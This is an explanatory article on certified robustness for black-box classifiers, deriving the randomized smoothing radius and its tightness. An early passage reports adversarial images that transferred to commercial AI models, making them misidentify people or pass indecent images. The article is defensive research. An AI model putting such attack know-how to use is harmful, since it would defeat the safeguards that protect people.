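# Tight robustness certificates for black-box classifiers, and what they can and cannot prove

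## What is a certified radius, and what does it mean to treat a classifier as a black box?

A robustness certificate is a proof that a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into classes, gives the same answer for every input within some distance of a given one. That distance is the certified radius. Researchers developed such certificates mainly for neural networks that label images, where a change too small for a person to notice can flip the label. Some certificates rely on analyzing the network's internals. Others treat the network as a black box, which means that whoever computes the certificate submits inputs and uses only the answers. The best-known black-box method is randomized smoothing, and a theorem shows that, for its standard version, no one can prove a larger radius from the same measurements.

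### Classifiers and small changes to their inputs

A classifier is a function f that takes a vector of n numbers and returns one of K labels. A color photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, for example, becomes a vector of 150,528 numbers, with three brightness values for each pixel. A neural network typically computes a score between 0 and 1 for each label, with the scores adding up to 1, and returns the label with the highest score. A classifier divides the space of all vectors into regions, one for each label, and the surfaces where regions meet are its decision boundaries.

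An adversarial example is an input x + δ that is very close to x but receives a different label. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, mentions altered images that made autonomous vehicles swerve into oncoming lanes and made classifiers mistake stop signs for speed limit signs. Much larger and newer models are also vulnerable. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) used publicly available image encoders and a technique from 2016 to compute small changes to pictures. The altered pictures also fooled commercial systems such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, whose weights the attackers had never seen. In hundreds of attempts to make six models misidentify people or let through indecent images, success rates ranged from 22% to 100%.

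Whether two inputs are "very close" depends on how the distance between them is measured. Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018) define the four usual measures in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*. For the change δ = (3, −4, 0), the ℓ0 size is 2, the number of nonzero entries; the ℓ1 size is 7, the sum of the absolute changes; the ℓ2 size is 5, the Euclidean length; and the ℓ∞ size is 4, the largest absolute change. A sticker on a stop sign is small in ℓ0 because it alters few pixels, though it may alter them completely. A slight change of lighting alters nearly every pixel, but each only a little, so it is small in ℓ∞.

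The inputs within distance r of x form a ball around x, whose shape depends on how distance is measured. In two dimensions the ℓ1 ball is a diamond, the ℓ2 ball a disc and the ℓ∞ ball a square, so a radius means little unless the distance is specified. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) note in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that, for images, an ℓ2 distance of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel by the full 255 brightness steps, or a thousand pixels by 8 steps each.

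For a given input x, the true radius is the distance to the nearest point where the classifier's answer changes. A certified radius is any number that provably does not exceed the true radius. Neither number shows whether the answer is right. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) make this point in *Position*, in response to looser descriptions of what certificates offer. For example, a classifier that returns "cat" for every input has an unlimited true radius everywhere, even though it is wrong whenever the input isn't a cat.

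### Failing to find an attack and proving that none exists

An attack is a search for an adversarial example. Finding one at distance 1.3 proves that the true radius is at most 1.3, but a failed attack shows only that this particular search failed, and the field's history gives little reason to infer more. Lecuyer and colleagues recount how one group proposed distillation, a training method, as a robust defense and another group soon broke it. Others argued that the small rotations and rescalings of a moving camera would make adversarial examples harmless in the real world, until someone built attacks that still worked under those changes.

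A certificate gives a lower bound on the true radius. The survey *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020) describes attacks as overestimating robustness and verification as underestimating it. If the best attack on some input succeeds at 1.3 and the best certificate reaches 0.5, the true radius lies between the two. The gap may exist because the attack is weak or because the proof is loose, and we can't tell which from the two numbers alone.

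*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) treats a certification procedure as a rule that takes an input and a radius and returns yes or no. The procedure is sound if a yes always means that no adversarial example exists within the radius. It is complete if a no always means that one does exist. A procedure that is sound but not complete is conservative, meaning that it sometimes refuses inputs that are in fact robust. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a procedure that always returns no is sound. The practical concern is how often a conservative procedure refuses robust inputs.

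Li, Xie and Li note that complete verification of neural networks is NP-complete, so every known algorithm has enormous running times on the worst cases. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee even a fixed fraction of the radius that a complete method would certify. In 2019 Cohen and colleagues put the practical limit of complete methods at networks with about 100,000 activations, far below what full-resolution image recognition then required. Many certificates are probabilistic as well as incomplete, which means they may return a false yes, but only with a small probability that the user fixes in advance, such as 0.1%.

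### White-box, black-box and gray-box access

White-box certificates use the network's architecture and parameters. Interval bound propagation, for instance, starts with a range of values for each input entry and computes a range for every unit, layer by layer, up to the output. If the lowest score in the predicted class's range is above the highest score in every other class's range, no input in the starting range changes the prediction. The computed ranges are usually wider than the values the network can reach, so the method is conservative. An engineer may also have to rework it for each new kind of layer.

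Black-box certificates use only the classifier's answers. *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (Ettedgui, Araujo and colleagues, 2022) explains that the person computing the certificate therefore cannot tell the classifier f apart from any other that would have given the same measurements. These classifiers form the consistent set, and a sound certificate must hold for all of them, including strange functions that no one would train.

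Gray-box certificates use a known property of the classifier as well as its answers, which narrows the set of classifiers consistent with what is known. For example, *Invariance-Aware Randomized Smoothing Certificates* (Schuchardt and Günnemann, 2022) studies classifiers of three-dimensional shapes whose design guarantees the same answer after a rotation. *Randomized Message-Interception Smoothing* (2023) similarly uses the paths along which graph neural networks can pass information from one node to another.

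All three terms describe the information the certifier uses, and the attacker may have more. In Zargarbashi and colleagues' setting, the adversary knows the model's architecture and parameters and lacks only the random noise that the defender will draw at test time. A black-box certificate can still hold against this adversary because it rules out every change within the radius, no matter how someone might find it.

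### Why queries alone certify nothing

*Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks* (2020) places black-box and white-box access at the two ends of a scale, along which more queries give more knowledge of f. But if the classifier is unrestricted, no number of queries is enough to certify even a small radius.

Suppose an auditor knows nothing about f beforehand and may query it N times, choosing each query based on the earlier answers. She then certifies a radius r > 0 around x, meaning that f is constant within distance r of x. The ball of radius r contains infinitely many points, so it contains a point z that she did not query. Let f′ be the classifier that agrees with f everywhere except at z, where it returns some other label. If the classifier had been f′, she would have made the same queries, received the same answers and issued the same certificate, which would have been false. So no sound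 procedure can certify a positive radius, however large N is.

Random queries do not help. At most countably many points have a positive probability of being among the N queries. We can choose z to be any other point, and then f and f′ produce the same record with probability one.

Finitely many queries are not enough even for a neural network, whose scores vary continuously and whose label therefore cannot flip at a single isolated point. The queries leave a small ball around z unqueried, and a continuous score can rise and fall again inside that ball. To rule this out, the auditor would need to know how steep the scores can be, which black-box queries cannot establish.

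*Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* (Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner, 2020) proves a version of this impossibility result for an auditor who only wants to estimate the share of inputs that the classifier gets wrong or leaves open to attack. The task remains impossible even if she need not distinguish a radius of 1 from a slightly larger one. It is impossible even for classifiers that label one point of the plane 1 and everything else 0, because that point can be anywhere she has not queried.

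She lacks the right kind of assumption. Suppose she knows that f splits the plane along a straight line, and that the attacker may move x by an ℓ1 distance of up to 1, so the points he can reach form a diamond around x. Ashtiani and colleagues show that she then needs only the labels of x and the diamond's four corners. If all five agree, the whole diamond lies on one side of the line. If the distance is ℓ2 instead, the diamond becomes a disc, and the same assumption doesn't give an exact answer, because a line can cut off a sliver of the disc between any two points she has tested. She can get an approximate answer by querying the corners of a polygon that contains the disc and fits inside a slightly larger one. If the larger disc's radius is ten percent greater, an octagon is enough. There are related limits on what testing can show about rare failures in general AI models.

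### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing gets past the unqueried point by certifying a different function. Start from any classifier f, the base classifier, and define the smoothed classifier g by

g(x) = the class c for which P(f(x + ε) = c) is largest, where ε ~ N(0, σ²I).

g(x) is the class that f is most likely to return when we add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every entry of x. The top-class probability, p, is the probability that f returns that class under this noise.

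Changing f at a single point z now has no effect on g, because the noise lands exactly on z with probability zero. Changing f on a small region moves the class probabilities at x by no more than the chance that the noise lands in that region. When x moves a little, the new cloud of noisy inputs still overlaps heavily with the old one, so the probability of each class can change only gradually. This is the limit on steepness that the auditor was missing, and it holds for every f, with no assumptions about the network. She still has to estimate p by sampling, which leaves a small probability that her estimate is misleading. For Gaussian noise and ℓ2 distance, the certified radius is then σΦ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function.

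The certificate applies to g and can fail to guarantee anything about f. For example, suppose inputs are single numbers and f returns "cat" everywhere except at 0.01, where it returns "dog". At x = 0, the true radius of f is 0.01. The smoothed classifier g returns "cat" at every input, so its true radius is unlimited. Linear classifiers with two classes are an exception, because Cohen and colleagues show that smoothing leaves them unchanged. With smoothing, the certified radius and the true radius are therefore those of g, and an operator who certifies g but keeps using f has no guarantee.

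Nobody can compute g's probabilities exactly when f is a neural network, so every answer takes many runs of f on noisy copies of the input. Zargarbashi and colleagues compare smoothing with a white-box method on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in a thousand classes, at a radius of 0.14. Smoothing gave correct and certified answers on 56% of images, with 2,000 runs per image. The white-box method, on a different network, reached 35% with a single run per image.

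The noise also destroys detail. In Cohen and colleagues' experiments on the same photographs, a smoothed classifier with σ = 0.25 labeled 67% of images correctly, and 49% were both labeled correctly and certified at an ℓ2 radius of at least 0.5. With σ = 1.00, larger radii could be certified, and 12% of images were labeled correctly and certified at a radius of 3.0, but accuracy without the certification requirement fell to 44%.

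In exchange, f can be almost anything, including a service the certifier can reach only over the internet. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) reports the first provable defense of online image-recognition services. The method uses a separately trained network to remove most of the noise from each image before passing it to the existing classifier. Its certified accuracy in that black-box setting was lower than what Cohen and colleagues had achieved with their own classifiers.

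At least two groups proposed similar noise-based defenses in 2017 and 2018 without guarantees. Lecuyer and colleagues supplied the first proof in 2018, using differential privacy, a theory of how to add randomness to a computation on a database so that altering one record barely changes the distribution of the results. They treated the image as the database and its pixels as the records, and obtained the first certified defense to work at the scale of ImageNet. Later that year Li, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise*, replaced the privacy inequalities with Rényi divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, and proved a larger ℓ2 radius for the same kind of classifier. Both ℓ2 bounds were loose, so g was always more robust than they indicated. In 2019 Cohen and colleagues proved a tight bound for Gaussian noise.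 Their radius is larger still, and they showed that for any change beyond it, some base classifier with the same class probabilities at x gives a smoothed classifier whose answer is different.

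## How is the certified radius derived, and why can no larger one be proved?

Cohen and colleagues derive the radius σΦ⁻¹(p) by solving a worst-case problem. Suppose the base classifier f returns "cat" with probability p on noisy copies of x. Among all classifiers with the same p, they find the one that returns "cat" least often on noisy copies of a nearby input x + δ. If "cat" is still that classifier's most common output there, the same is true of every classifier with that p, including f. The problem has an exact solution, which also shows that no larger radius can be proved from p alone.

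For example, if the two classes are "cat" and "dog", the noise has standard deviation σ = 0.5, and the top class at x is "cat" with probability p = 0.9, then the certified radius is 0.64.

### Classifiers that agree at x and differ nearby

With two classes, the smoothed classifier g returns "cat" at x + δ when f returns "cat" on more than half of the noisy copies of x + δ. Schuchardt and Günnemann write the worst case as a constrained minimization. In the notation used here, the task is to

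minimize P(f(x + δ + ε) = cat) over all classifiers f, subject to P(f(x + ε) = cat) ≥ p.

The result depends heavily on where f's "dog" region lies. Let s be a point's position along the direction of δ, with x at s = 0. For a shift of length 0.4, x + δ is at s = 0.4. The four classifiers below all return "cat" with probability 0.9 at x.

| Where f returns "dog" | Probability of "cat" at x | Probability of "cat" at x + δ |
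|---|---|---|
| Behind x, at s < −0.64 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| More than 0.64 from x in one direction at right angles to δ | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| On both sides, at s < −0.82 and s > 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| Ahead of x, at s > 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.685 |

The classifier in the bottom row has its whole "dog" region on the side that the inputs shift toward. Its boundary is a flat surface at right angles to δ, so the classifier is linear and its "cat" region is a half-space, meaning everything on one side of that surface. No classifier with p = 0.9 does worse at this shift. To prove this, we compare the two clouds of noisy inputs point by point.

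### The likelihood ratio

Let Λ(z) be the density at z of the noisy copies of x + δ, divided by the density at z of the noisy copies of x. Statisticians call this a likelihood ratio. Both densities are Gaussian with the same σ, so

Λ(z) = exp(−‖z − x − δ‖²/2σ²) / exp(−‖z − x‖²/2σ²).

Expanding the first square gives ‖z − x‖² − 2‖δ‖s + ‖δ‖². The term ‖z − x‖² cancels against the denominator, and every coordinate except s disappears with it:

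Λ(z) = exp(‖δ‖s/σ² − ‖δ‖²/2σ²).

For σ = 0.5 and a shift of 0.4, the ratio is exp(1.6s − 0.32). It equals 0.73 at x, 1 halfway between the two inputs, 1.38 at x + δ and 2.02 at s = 0.64. The ratio is constant on any flat surface perpendicular to δ and increases in the direction of δ, so the problem reduces to the single number s, even though each image has 150,528 numbers.

### The exchange argument

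To build the worst classifier, we choose a "cat" region that contains at least 90% of the cloud around x and as little as possible of the cloud around x + δ. If a small patch around z contains some fraction of the first cloud, it contains Λ(z) times that fraction of the second. The best strategy is therefore to add the patches with the smallest Λ first and stop at 90% of the first cloud. Because Λ rises with s, the resulting region includes everything up to some value of s, which is a half-space. *Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing* (2023) describes the least robust model similarly, as one that answers "cat" at points that are likely under noise around the original input and unlikely under noise around the shifted one.

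To prove this, let X be a random noisy copy of x, and let Y be a random noisy copy of x + δ. Let S be the region where Λ ≤ t, with t chosen so that P(X ∈ S) = p. Let C be the "cat" region of any other classifier that meets the constraint, so P(X ∈ C) ≥ p. Let L be the points in S but not in C, and let G be the points in C but not in S. Removing L from S and adding G gives C.

- Since C holds at least as much of the cloud around x as S does, P(X ∈ G) ≥ P(X ∈ L).
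- Every point of G has a ratio above t, so P(Y ∈ G) ≥ t·P(X ∈ G).
- Every point of L has a ratio of at most t, so P(Y ∈ L) ≤ t·P(X ∈ L).

Therefore

P(Y ∈ C) − P(Y ∈ S) = P(Y ∈ G) − P(Y ∈ L) ≥ t·[P(X ∈ G) − P(X ∈ L)] ≥ 0.

Every exchange leaves the probability of "cat" at x + δ the same or higher, so among classifiers with the same probability of "cat" at x, the half-space has the lowest probability of "cat" at x + δ. Cohen and colleagues' version of the proof also covers randomized base classifiers, by letting each point belong partly to one class and partly to another.

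This is the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson published in 1933 as a result about statistical tests. Suppose a statistician sees one noisy image and has to decide whether it came from x or from x + δ. When the truth is x, she may wrongly say "x + δ" at most 10% of the time. The lemma shows that she catches the most true cases of x + δ under that limit by saying "x + δ" exactly where Λ is large. With a shift of 0.4, this best test catches only 31.5% of them. A base classifier with p = 0.9 is also such a test if we read "dog" as "x + δ", so it can answer "dog" at most 31.5% of the time at the shifted input.

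### The radius

It remains to compute the two probabilities. Under noise around x, the position s has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, so the half-space s ≤ c contains a share Φ(c/σ) of the cloud. Setting this share equal to p gives c = σΦ⁻¹(p), or 0.64 in the example. Under noise around x + δ, s has the same spread but its mean is ‖δ‖. The share of that cloud in the half-space is

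Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ),

and this is the lowest probability that "cat" can have at x + δ. For a shift of 0.4 it equals Φ(1.28 − 0.80) = 0.685. For a shift of 0.64 it is exactly one half, because the shifted input then sits on the boundary of the worst-case classifier. In general the bound exceeds one half as long as

‖δ‖ < R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

That is the two-class case of Cohen and colleagues' Theorem 1. The direction of δ does not appear in the formula because the Gaussian noise has the same distribution in every direction, so the certified region is an ℓ2 ball. The bound also rises with p, so replacing p with a lower bound on it gives a smaller but still valid radius. Zargarbashi and colleagues use the same formula in 2026 as the standard certificate for Gaussian noise, whatever the model's architecture.

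A radius of 0.70 can't be proved from the same information. For any shift of length 0.70, there is a half-space classifier whose boundary lies 0.64 from x in that direction. At x it returns "cat" with probability 0.9, matching the measured value. At the shifted input that probability falls to Φ(1.28 − 1.40) = 0.45, so g returns "dog". We can't distinguish this classifier from f using p alone, so neither more computing power nor a cleverer proof would help.

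The counterexample to any larger radius is a linear classifier, whose decision regions are half-spaces. A skeptic could dismiss the counterexample for finitely many queries as unrealistic, because that function changes its answer at a single hidden point. But a linear classifier has continuous scores, and any common neural network can represent one. Assuming that f has continuous scores, or that it is a neural network, is therefore not enough to prove a larger radius. That would take a further measurement, or a known property of f, that rules out the half-space.

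### More than two classes

With more than two classes, "cat" can win with less than half of the answers. The general form of Theorem 1 therefore uses two numbers: pA, a lower bound on the probability of the top class at x, and pB, an upper bound on the probability of each other class. The radius is

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

The proof uses the exchange argument twice. As before, the top class has a probability of at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ) at x + δ. To bound a rival class's probability there, we find the region that contains at most a share pB of the cloud around x and as much as possible of the cloud around x + δ. This region is the half-space farthest along δ, where Λ is highest, so the rival's probability is at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + ‖δ‖/σ). The top class remains more probable than the rival if Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ is greater than Φ⁻¹(pB) + ‖δ‖/σ, which rearranges to ‖δ‖ < R.

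Suppose f returns "cat" with probability 0.9 at x, and "dog" and "fox" with probability 0.05 each. The two-number formula then gives a radius of 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.64) = 0.73, compared with 0.64 from the one-number formula. The gain matters more when the top class has no majority. If "cat" has probability 0.45 and no rival has more than 0.20, the one-number formula gives no certificate, while the two-number formula gives a radius of 0.18. If a single rival has all the remaining probability, then pB = 1 − pA and the two-number formula reduces to σΦ⁻¹(pA). Cohen and colleagues use this simpler form in their experiments because they observed that the remaining probability typically goes to one runner-up.

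Their Theorem 2 proves that the general radius is also tight. If pA + pB ≤ 1, then for every δ longer than R there is a base classifier that satisfies both bounds at x but makes g(x + δ) differ from the top class. The construction stacks the classes in layers along δ. In the three-class example, f returns "cat" up to s = 0.64, "fox" between 0.64 and 0.82, and "dog" beyond 0.82. The radius of 0.73 is midway between 0.64 and 0.82. At that shift, "cat" and "dog" tie with a probability of about 0.43 each, and any longer shift puts "dog" ahead.

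The condition pA + pB ≤ 1 keeps the layers from overlapping. Assuming it loses no generality, because if the sum is greater than 1, replacing pB with 1 − pA gives a valid and larger radius. The construction also needs enough other classes to fill the gap between the layers without any of them exceeding pB. The exact probabilities always allow this. Loose bounds may not, but then the fact that probabilities add up to 1 already gives a higher pA.

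Theorem 2 allows a different classifier for each δ, so it doesn't imply that any single classifier changes its answer in every direction just beyond R, or that a given classifier does so in even one direction. In the terms of the next section, the bound is pointwise tight, because at each shifted input some classifier in the consistent set attains it.

### Linear classifiers

For a two-class linear classifier, the certified radius equals the true radius at every input. Let f return "cat" when wᵀx + b is positive and "dog" when it is negative, where w is a vector of weights and b is a constant. The distance from x to the boundary is D = |wᵀx + b|/‖w‖. Smoothing doesn't change f's predictions, because symmetric noise centered at x has more than half of its probability on x's side of the boundary.

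Only the component of the noise at right angles to the boundary can carry a noisy input across it. That component has standard deviation σ, so f returns the top class with probability p = Φ(D/σ). Theorem 1 then gives

R = σΦ⁻¹(Φ(D/σ)) = D.

When the boundary is flat, the noise level cancels out and the certified radius equals the distance D to the boundary. If D = 0.64, noise with σ = 0.5 gives p = 0.9 and noise with σ = 1 gives p = 0.74, but the radius is 0.64 both times. A shift straight toward the boundary changes the answer as soon as its length exceeds D, so no larger radius would be correct for this classifier.

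Cohen and colleagues note that this sense of "tight" differs from the one in Theorem 2. In Theorem 2 we fix a shift longer than R and find a classifier whose answer changes, whereas for linear classifiers we can fix the classifier and find a shift just beyond R that changes its answer. They also show that other classifiers can lack this property, so a tight radius alone is no evidence that an adversarial example lies just outside it.

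### A limit on how fast the probability can change

*Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (2019) and *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) soon afterward gave the same result in a more compact form. If p(x) is the probability that f returns "cat" on noisy copies of x, then Φ⁻¹(p(x)) is 1/σ-Lipschitz, which means that it changes by at most d/σ between two inputs a distance d apart.

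In the example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28, and with σ = 0.5 this value can fall by at most 2 per unit of distance. It has to fall to 0 before "dog" can tie with the top class, which takes a distance of at least 1.28/2 = 0.64. To get the two-number radius, we apply the limit to both the top class and its rival. The gap between their values can shrink by at most 2/σ per unit of distance, which explains the factor of one half in σ/2. The statement also holds for base classifiers that return a score between 0 and 1 instead of a label.

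Salman and colleagues prove it by bounding the slope of p(x) at a single point. The exchange argument again shows that, among all classifiers with a given value of p there, a half-space makes p(x) change fastest in a given direction. Its slope is φ(Φ⁻¹(p))/σ, where φ is the standard normal density. The slope of Φ⁻¹ at p is 1/φ(Φ⁻¹(p)). By the chain rule, the slope of Φ⁻¹(p(x)) is the product of the two slopes, so it is at most 1/σ, whatever the value of p.

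Adding up the local limits along the path from x to x + δ gives a tight bound here, because a single function reaches the limit at every step. Such sums are often loose because no single function does this. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) note in *Tight Second-Order Certificates for Randomized Smoothing* that the slope takes its maximum possible value when the base classifier is linear. A half-space whose boundary is perpendicular to δ keeps the slope at that maximum all the way from x to x + δ.

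The transformation Φ⁻¹ gives a larger radius because it accounts for how the maximum rate at which p(x) can fall depends on its current value. With σ = 0.5, that rate is 0.80 per unit of distance when p(x) is 0.5, but only 0.35 when it is 0.9. If we allowed the steepest rate everywhere, we would certify a radius of 0.50 in the example instead of 0.64, and only 0.63 even with p = 1. Salman and colleagues likewise observe that their own constant limit on how fast p(x) can change gives a finite radius however large p is, whereas the radius from Φ⁻¹ grows without bound as p approaches 1.

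### Why the earlier bounds were looser

The two earlier proofs concern the same smoothed classifier. For σ = 0.5, p = 0.9 and two classes, Lecuyer and colleagues' formula gives a radius of about 0.20 and Li and colleagues' gives about 0.52, compared with the tight radius of 0.64. The worst-case classifier still returns "cat" on 81% of noisy copies at a shift of 0.20 and on 60% at a shift of 0.52.

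Lecuyer and colleagues rely on an inequality from differential privacy. For every region S, with X and Y as before,

P(Y ∈ S) ≤ e^β·P(X ∈ S) + γ,

and the same holds with X and Y exchanged. The constants β and γ depend on the noise and on the length of the shift. An inequality of this form can be exact. Take a shift of 0.4 and set e^β = 2.02, the likelihood ratio at the worst-case boundary. The smallest γ for which the inequality holds for every region is then 0.113. Since f returns "dog" with probability 0.1 at x, it can do so with probability at most 2.02 × 0.1 + 0.113 = 0.315 at x + δ, which matches the tight bound.

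Much of the slack comes from the value of γ. Lecuyer and colleagues take it from a standard formula for Gaussian noise, γ = 1.25·exp(−σ²β²/2‖δ‖²), which gives a valid value but a larger one than necessary. In this example it gives 0.85 where 0.113 would do, and the resulting upper limit on the probability of "dog" is above 1, so it is useless. They also use the same pair of constants to limit how far "cat" can fall and how far "dog" can rise, although the best constants for the two limits are different.

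Privacy theory can also give a radius without this loss. *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing* (2024) derives the guarantee of randomized smoothing from f-differential privacy, a later definition in which f is a curve, not the classifier. For each rate of false alarms, the curve gives the lowest rate of missed cases that any test can achieve. For Gaussian noise, the Neyman–Pearson lemma supplies the same information, and the resulting radius is tight.

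Li and colleagues use Rényi divergence instead. They compute the minimum divergence between the old and new distributions of labels needed to turn a 90–10 split between "cat" and "dog" into an even one. The divergence between the original and shifted clouds of noisy inputs is α‖δ‖²/2σ², where they choose α > 1 to get the largest radius. Applying f to both clouds can't increase the divergence, so the answer can't change if the shift is short enough to keep the divergence below that minimum.

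Each step is valid, but the last one is not tight. A classifier reduces each cloud to the frequencies of two labels, which discards part of the difference between the clouds. The bound allows for a classifier that turns all of that divergence into a change of labels, but no such classifier exists. In a later version of their paper, Li and colleagues note that their method gives a tight ℓ1 radius for two classes when Laplace noise replaces Gaussian noise, so the looseness depends on the noise as well as the method.

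Later work connected these approaches, as Rose and Oprea (2026) describe in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*. Krishnamurthy Dvijotham and colleagues showed in 2020 how to compute certificates from a broad family of divergences. Most of these divergences give loose bounds, but hockey-stick divergences can recover the tight one. For a given multiplier e^β of at least 1, the hockey-stick divergence is the smallest γ for which the privacy inequality holds for every region. The tight certificate uses two such divergences, with separate multipliers for the top class and the runner-up.

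Looser bounds are still useful when the noise is more complicated. Rose and Oprea certify models against tampering with their training data, using noise that includes drawing a random subset of that data. The likelihood ratio then involves a sum over an enormous number of possible subsets, so the calculation that was simple for two Gaussians is usually infeasible. Rose and Oprea recommend hockey-stick divergences when these can be computed, and Rényi divergences otherwise.

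## What exactly does "pointwise tight" mean?

A bound is pointwise tight if, at each shifted input, some classifier that fits the measurements attains it. That classifier need not be the one being certified, which may be far more robust than the bound guarantees. A bound can also be tight for one kind of noise, measurement or distance and loose for another, so calling it tight means little without specifying all three.

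### Pointwise and regional certificates

Lee, Yuan and colleagues (2019), in *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers*, extended the worst-case argument from Gaussian noise to many other noise distributions. As before, let X be a random noisy copy of x and Y a random noisy copy of the shifted input x + δ. If f returns "cat" with probability p at x, the pointwise certificate for the shift δ is

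ρ(p) = the minimum of P(h(Y) = cat) over all classifiers h with P(h(X) = cat) = p.

ρ(p) is the minimum probability of "cat" at x + δ over the consistent set. Since f belongs to that set, its probability there can't be lower than ρ(p). The certificate is tight because some member of the set attains the minimum, so any larger lower bound would be false for that member. For Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5, p = 0.9 and a shift of 0.4, ρ(p) is 0.685, as in the previous section.

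The regional certificate is a distance. To find it, we take the lowest value of ρ(p) over all shifts of length at most r, and increase r for as long as that value stays above one half:

R = the largest r such that ρ(p) > 1/2 for every shift shorter than r.

For Gaussian noise and ℓ2 distance, all shifts of the same length give the same ρ(p), so checking one direction is enough. With other noise, finding the worst direction is a separate problem.

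### A greedy algorithm for the worst case

To compute ρ(p), Lee and colleagues divide the inputs into regions where the likelihood ratio Λ is constant. They sort the regions from lowest to highest Λ and label them "cat" in that order until the labeled regions contain a share p of the noisy copies of x. If the last region would take the total past p, the worst-case classifier returns "cat" there only part of the time. ρ(p) is the share of the noisy copies of x + δ that this classifier labels "cat". The exchange argument shows that no other assignment with the same share p at x gives a smaller share at x + δ. For Gaussian noise, the regions become infinitely thin slices, and the ones labeled "cat" form the half-space.

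*Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same calculation as a fractional knapsack problem. The problem is to choose noisy inputs with a fixed total probability at x and the smallest possible total probability at x + δ. It is fractional because an input can be included in part.

The calculation is short for uniform noise, where we add an independent random number between −γ and γ to each entry of x. The noisy copies of x fill a cube with sides of length 2γ, and the noisy copies of x + δ fill a second cube of the same size. Λ is 0 in the part of the first cube outside the second, 1 where the cubes overlap, and infinite in the part of the second cube outside the first.

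Take γ = 1, p = 0.9 and a shift of 0.4 in a single entry. The part of the first cube outside the second holds 20% of the noisy copies of x and none of the noisy copies of x + δ. The worst-case classifier returns "cat" there. To reach 90% at x, it must also return "cat" on a part of the overlap that holds another 70% of the noisy copies of x. Any part of the overlap holds the same share of noisy copies for both inputs, so this adds 70% at x + δ too. The classifier returns "dog" everywhere else, so ρ(p) = 0.7. In general, ρ(p) is p minus the share of the first cube that lies outside the second, or 0 if that share is larger than p.

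For the ℓ1 radius we need the worst shift of a given ℓ1 length r. If the attacker moves one entry by r, a share r/2γ of the first cube leaves the overlap. If he splits the same length between two entries, moving them by a and b, the overlap is

(1 − a/2γ)(1 − b/2γ) = 1 − (a + b)/2γ + ab/4γ².

The last term makes the overlap larger than before, so the worst shift puts everything into one entry. The lowest possible probability of "cat" is then p − r/2γ, which is above one half as long as

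r < 2pγ − γ.

In the example the radius is 0.8. Lee and colleagues offer this mainly as an illustration and consider the radius inadequate because it can't exceed γ even when p = 1. The noise never lands outside the cube, so a classifier that returns "cat" throughout the cube may return "dog" everywhere outside it.

The main application is to inputs whose entries take only finitely many values, with ℓ0 distance. Suppose x is a string of bits and the noise flips each bit with probability 0.2. If the attacker changes one bit, Λ depends only on the noisy value of that bit. The bit has its original value in 80% of the noisy copies of x and 20% of the noisy copies of x + δ, and the opposite value in the other 20% and 80%. With p = 0.9, the worst-case classifier returns "cat" on all inputs where the bit has its original value and on half of those where it has the opposite value. This gives ρ(p)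 = 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6, so no change to a single bit can alter the answer. If the attacker changes two bits, ρ(p) falls to 0.30, so the certified radius is 1.

By symmetry, it doesn't matter which bits the attacker changes. Lee and colleagues can therefore compute in advance the value that p must exceed for each radius, then look up the radius for any input. In the example, these values are 0.875 for one changed bit and 0.969 for two.

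The "half of the region" in this calculation affects what "tight" means. With continuous noise, a classifier can always split a region so that exactly the required share is "cat", but with discrete noise, single inputs have positive probability, and there may be no way to divide them to give that share. Delattre and colleagues note that the worst case may then need a classifier that answers at random on some inputs. The bound still holds if f is deterministic, but it is guaranteed to be tight only over the larger set that includes randomized classifiers.

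### What tightness depends on

In *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020) proved a single formula for the tight ℓ1 radius when the noise in each entry is independent and comes from a symmetric distribution whose log-density is concave. The radius is the value that the noise in one entry stays below with probability p. The formula covers Gaussian, uniform and Laplace noise, which give the following radii at a standard deviation of 0.5.

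| Noise in each entry | Tight ℓ1 radius for p = 0.9 | Tight ℓ1 radius for p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.64 | 1.16 |
| Uniform | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| Laplace | 0.57 | 1.38 |

All six radii are tight. They don't contradict one another, because each kind of noise turns the same f into a different smoothed classifier. In practice p would differ too, since f may be more robust to one kind of noise than another. Tightness is therefore no reason to prefer one noise distribution to another.

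Tightness also depends on how distance is measured. With uniform noise, γ = 1, p = 0.9 and inputs with two entries, the tight ℓ1 radius is 0.80 but the tight ℓ∞ radius is 0.45, because an ℓ∞ attacker can move both entries by the full amount.

Another measurement or a known property of f shrinks the consistent set, so the old bound remains sound but may no longer be tight. For instance, Lee and colleagues obtain larger radii when they know that f is a decision tree.

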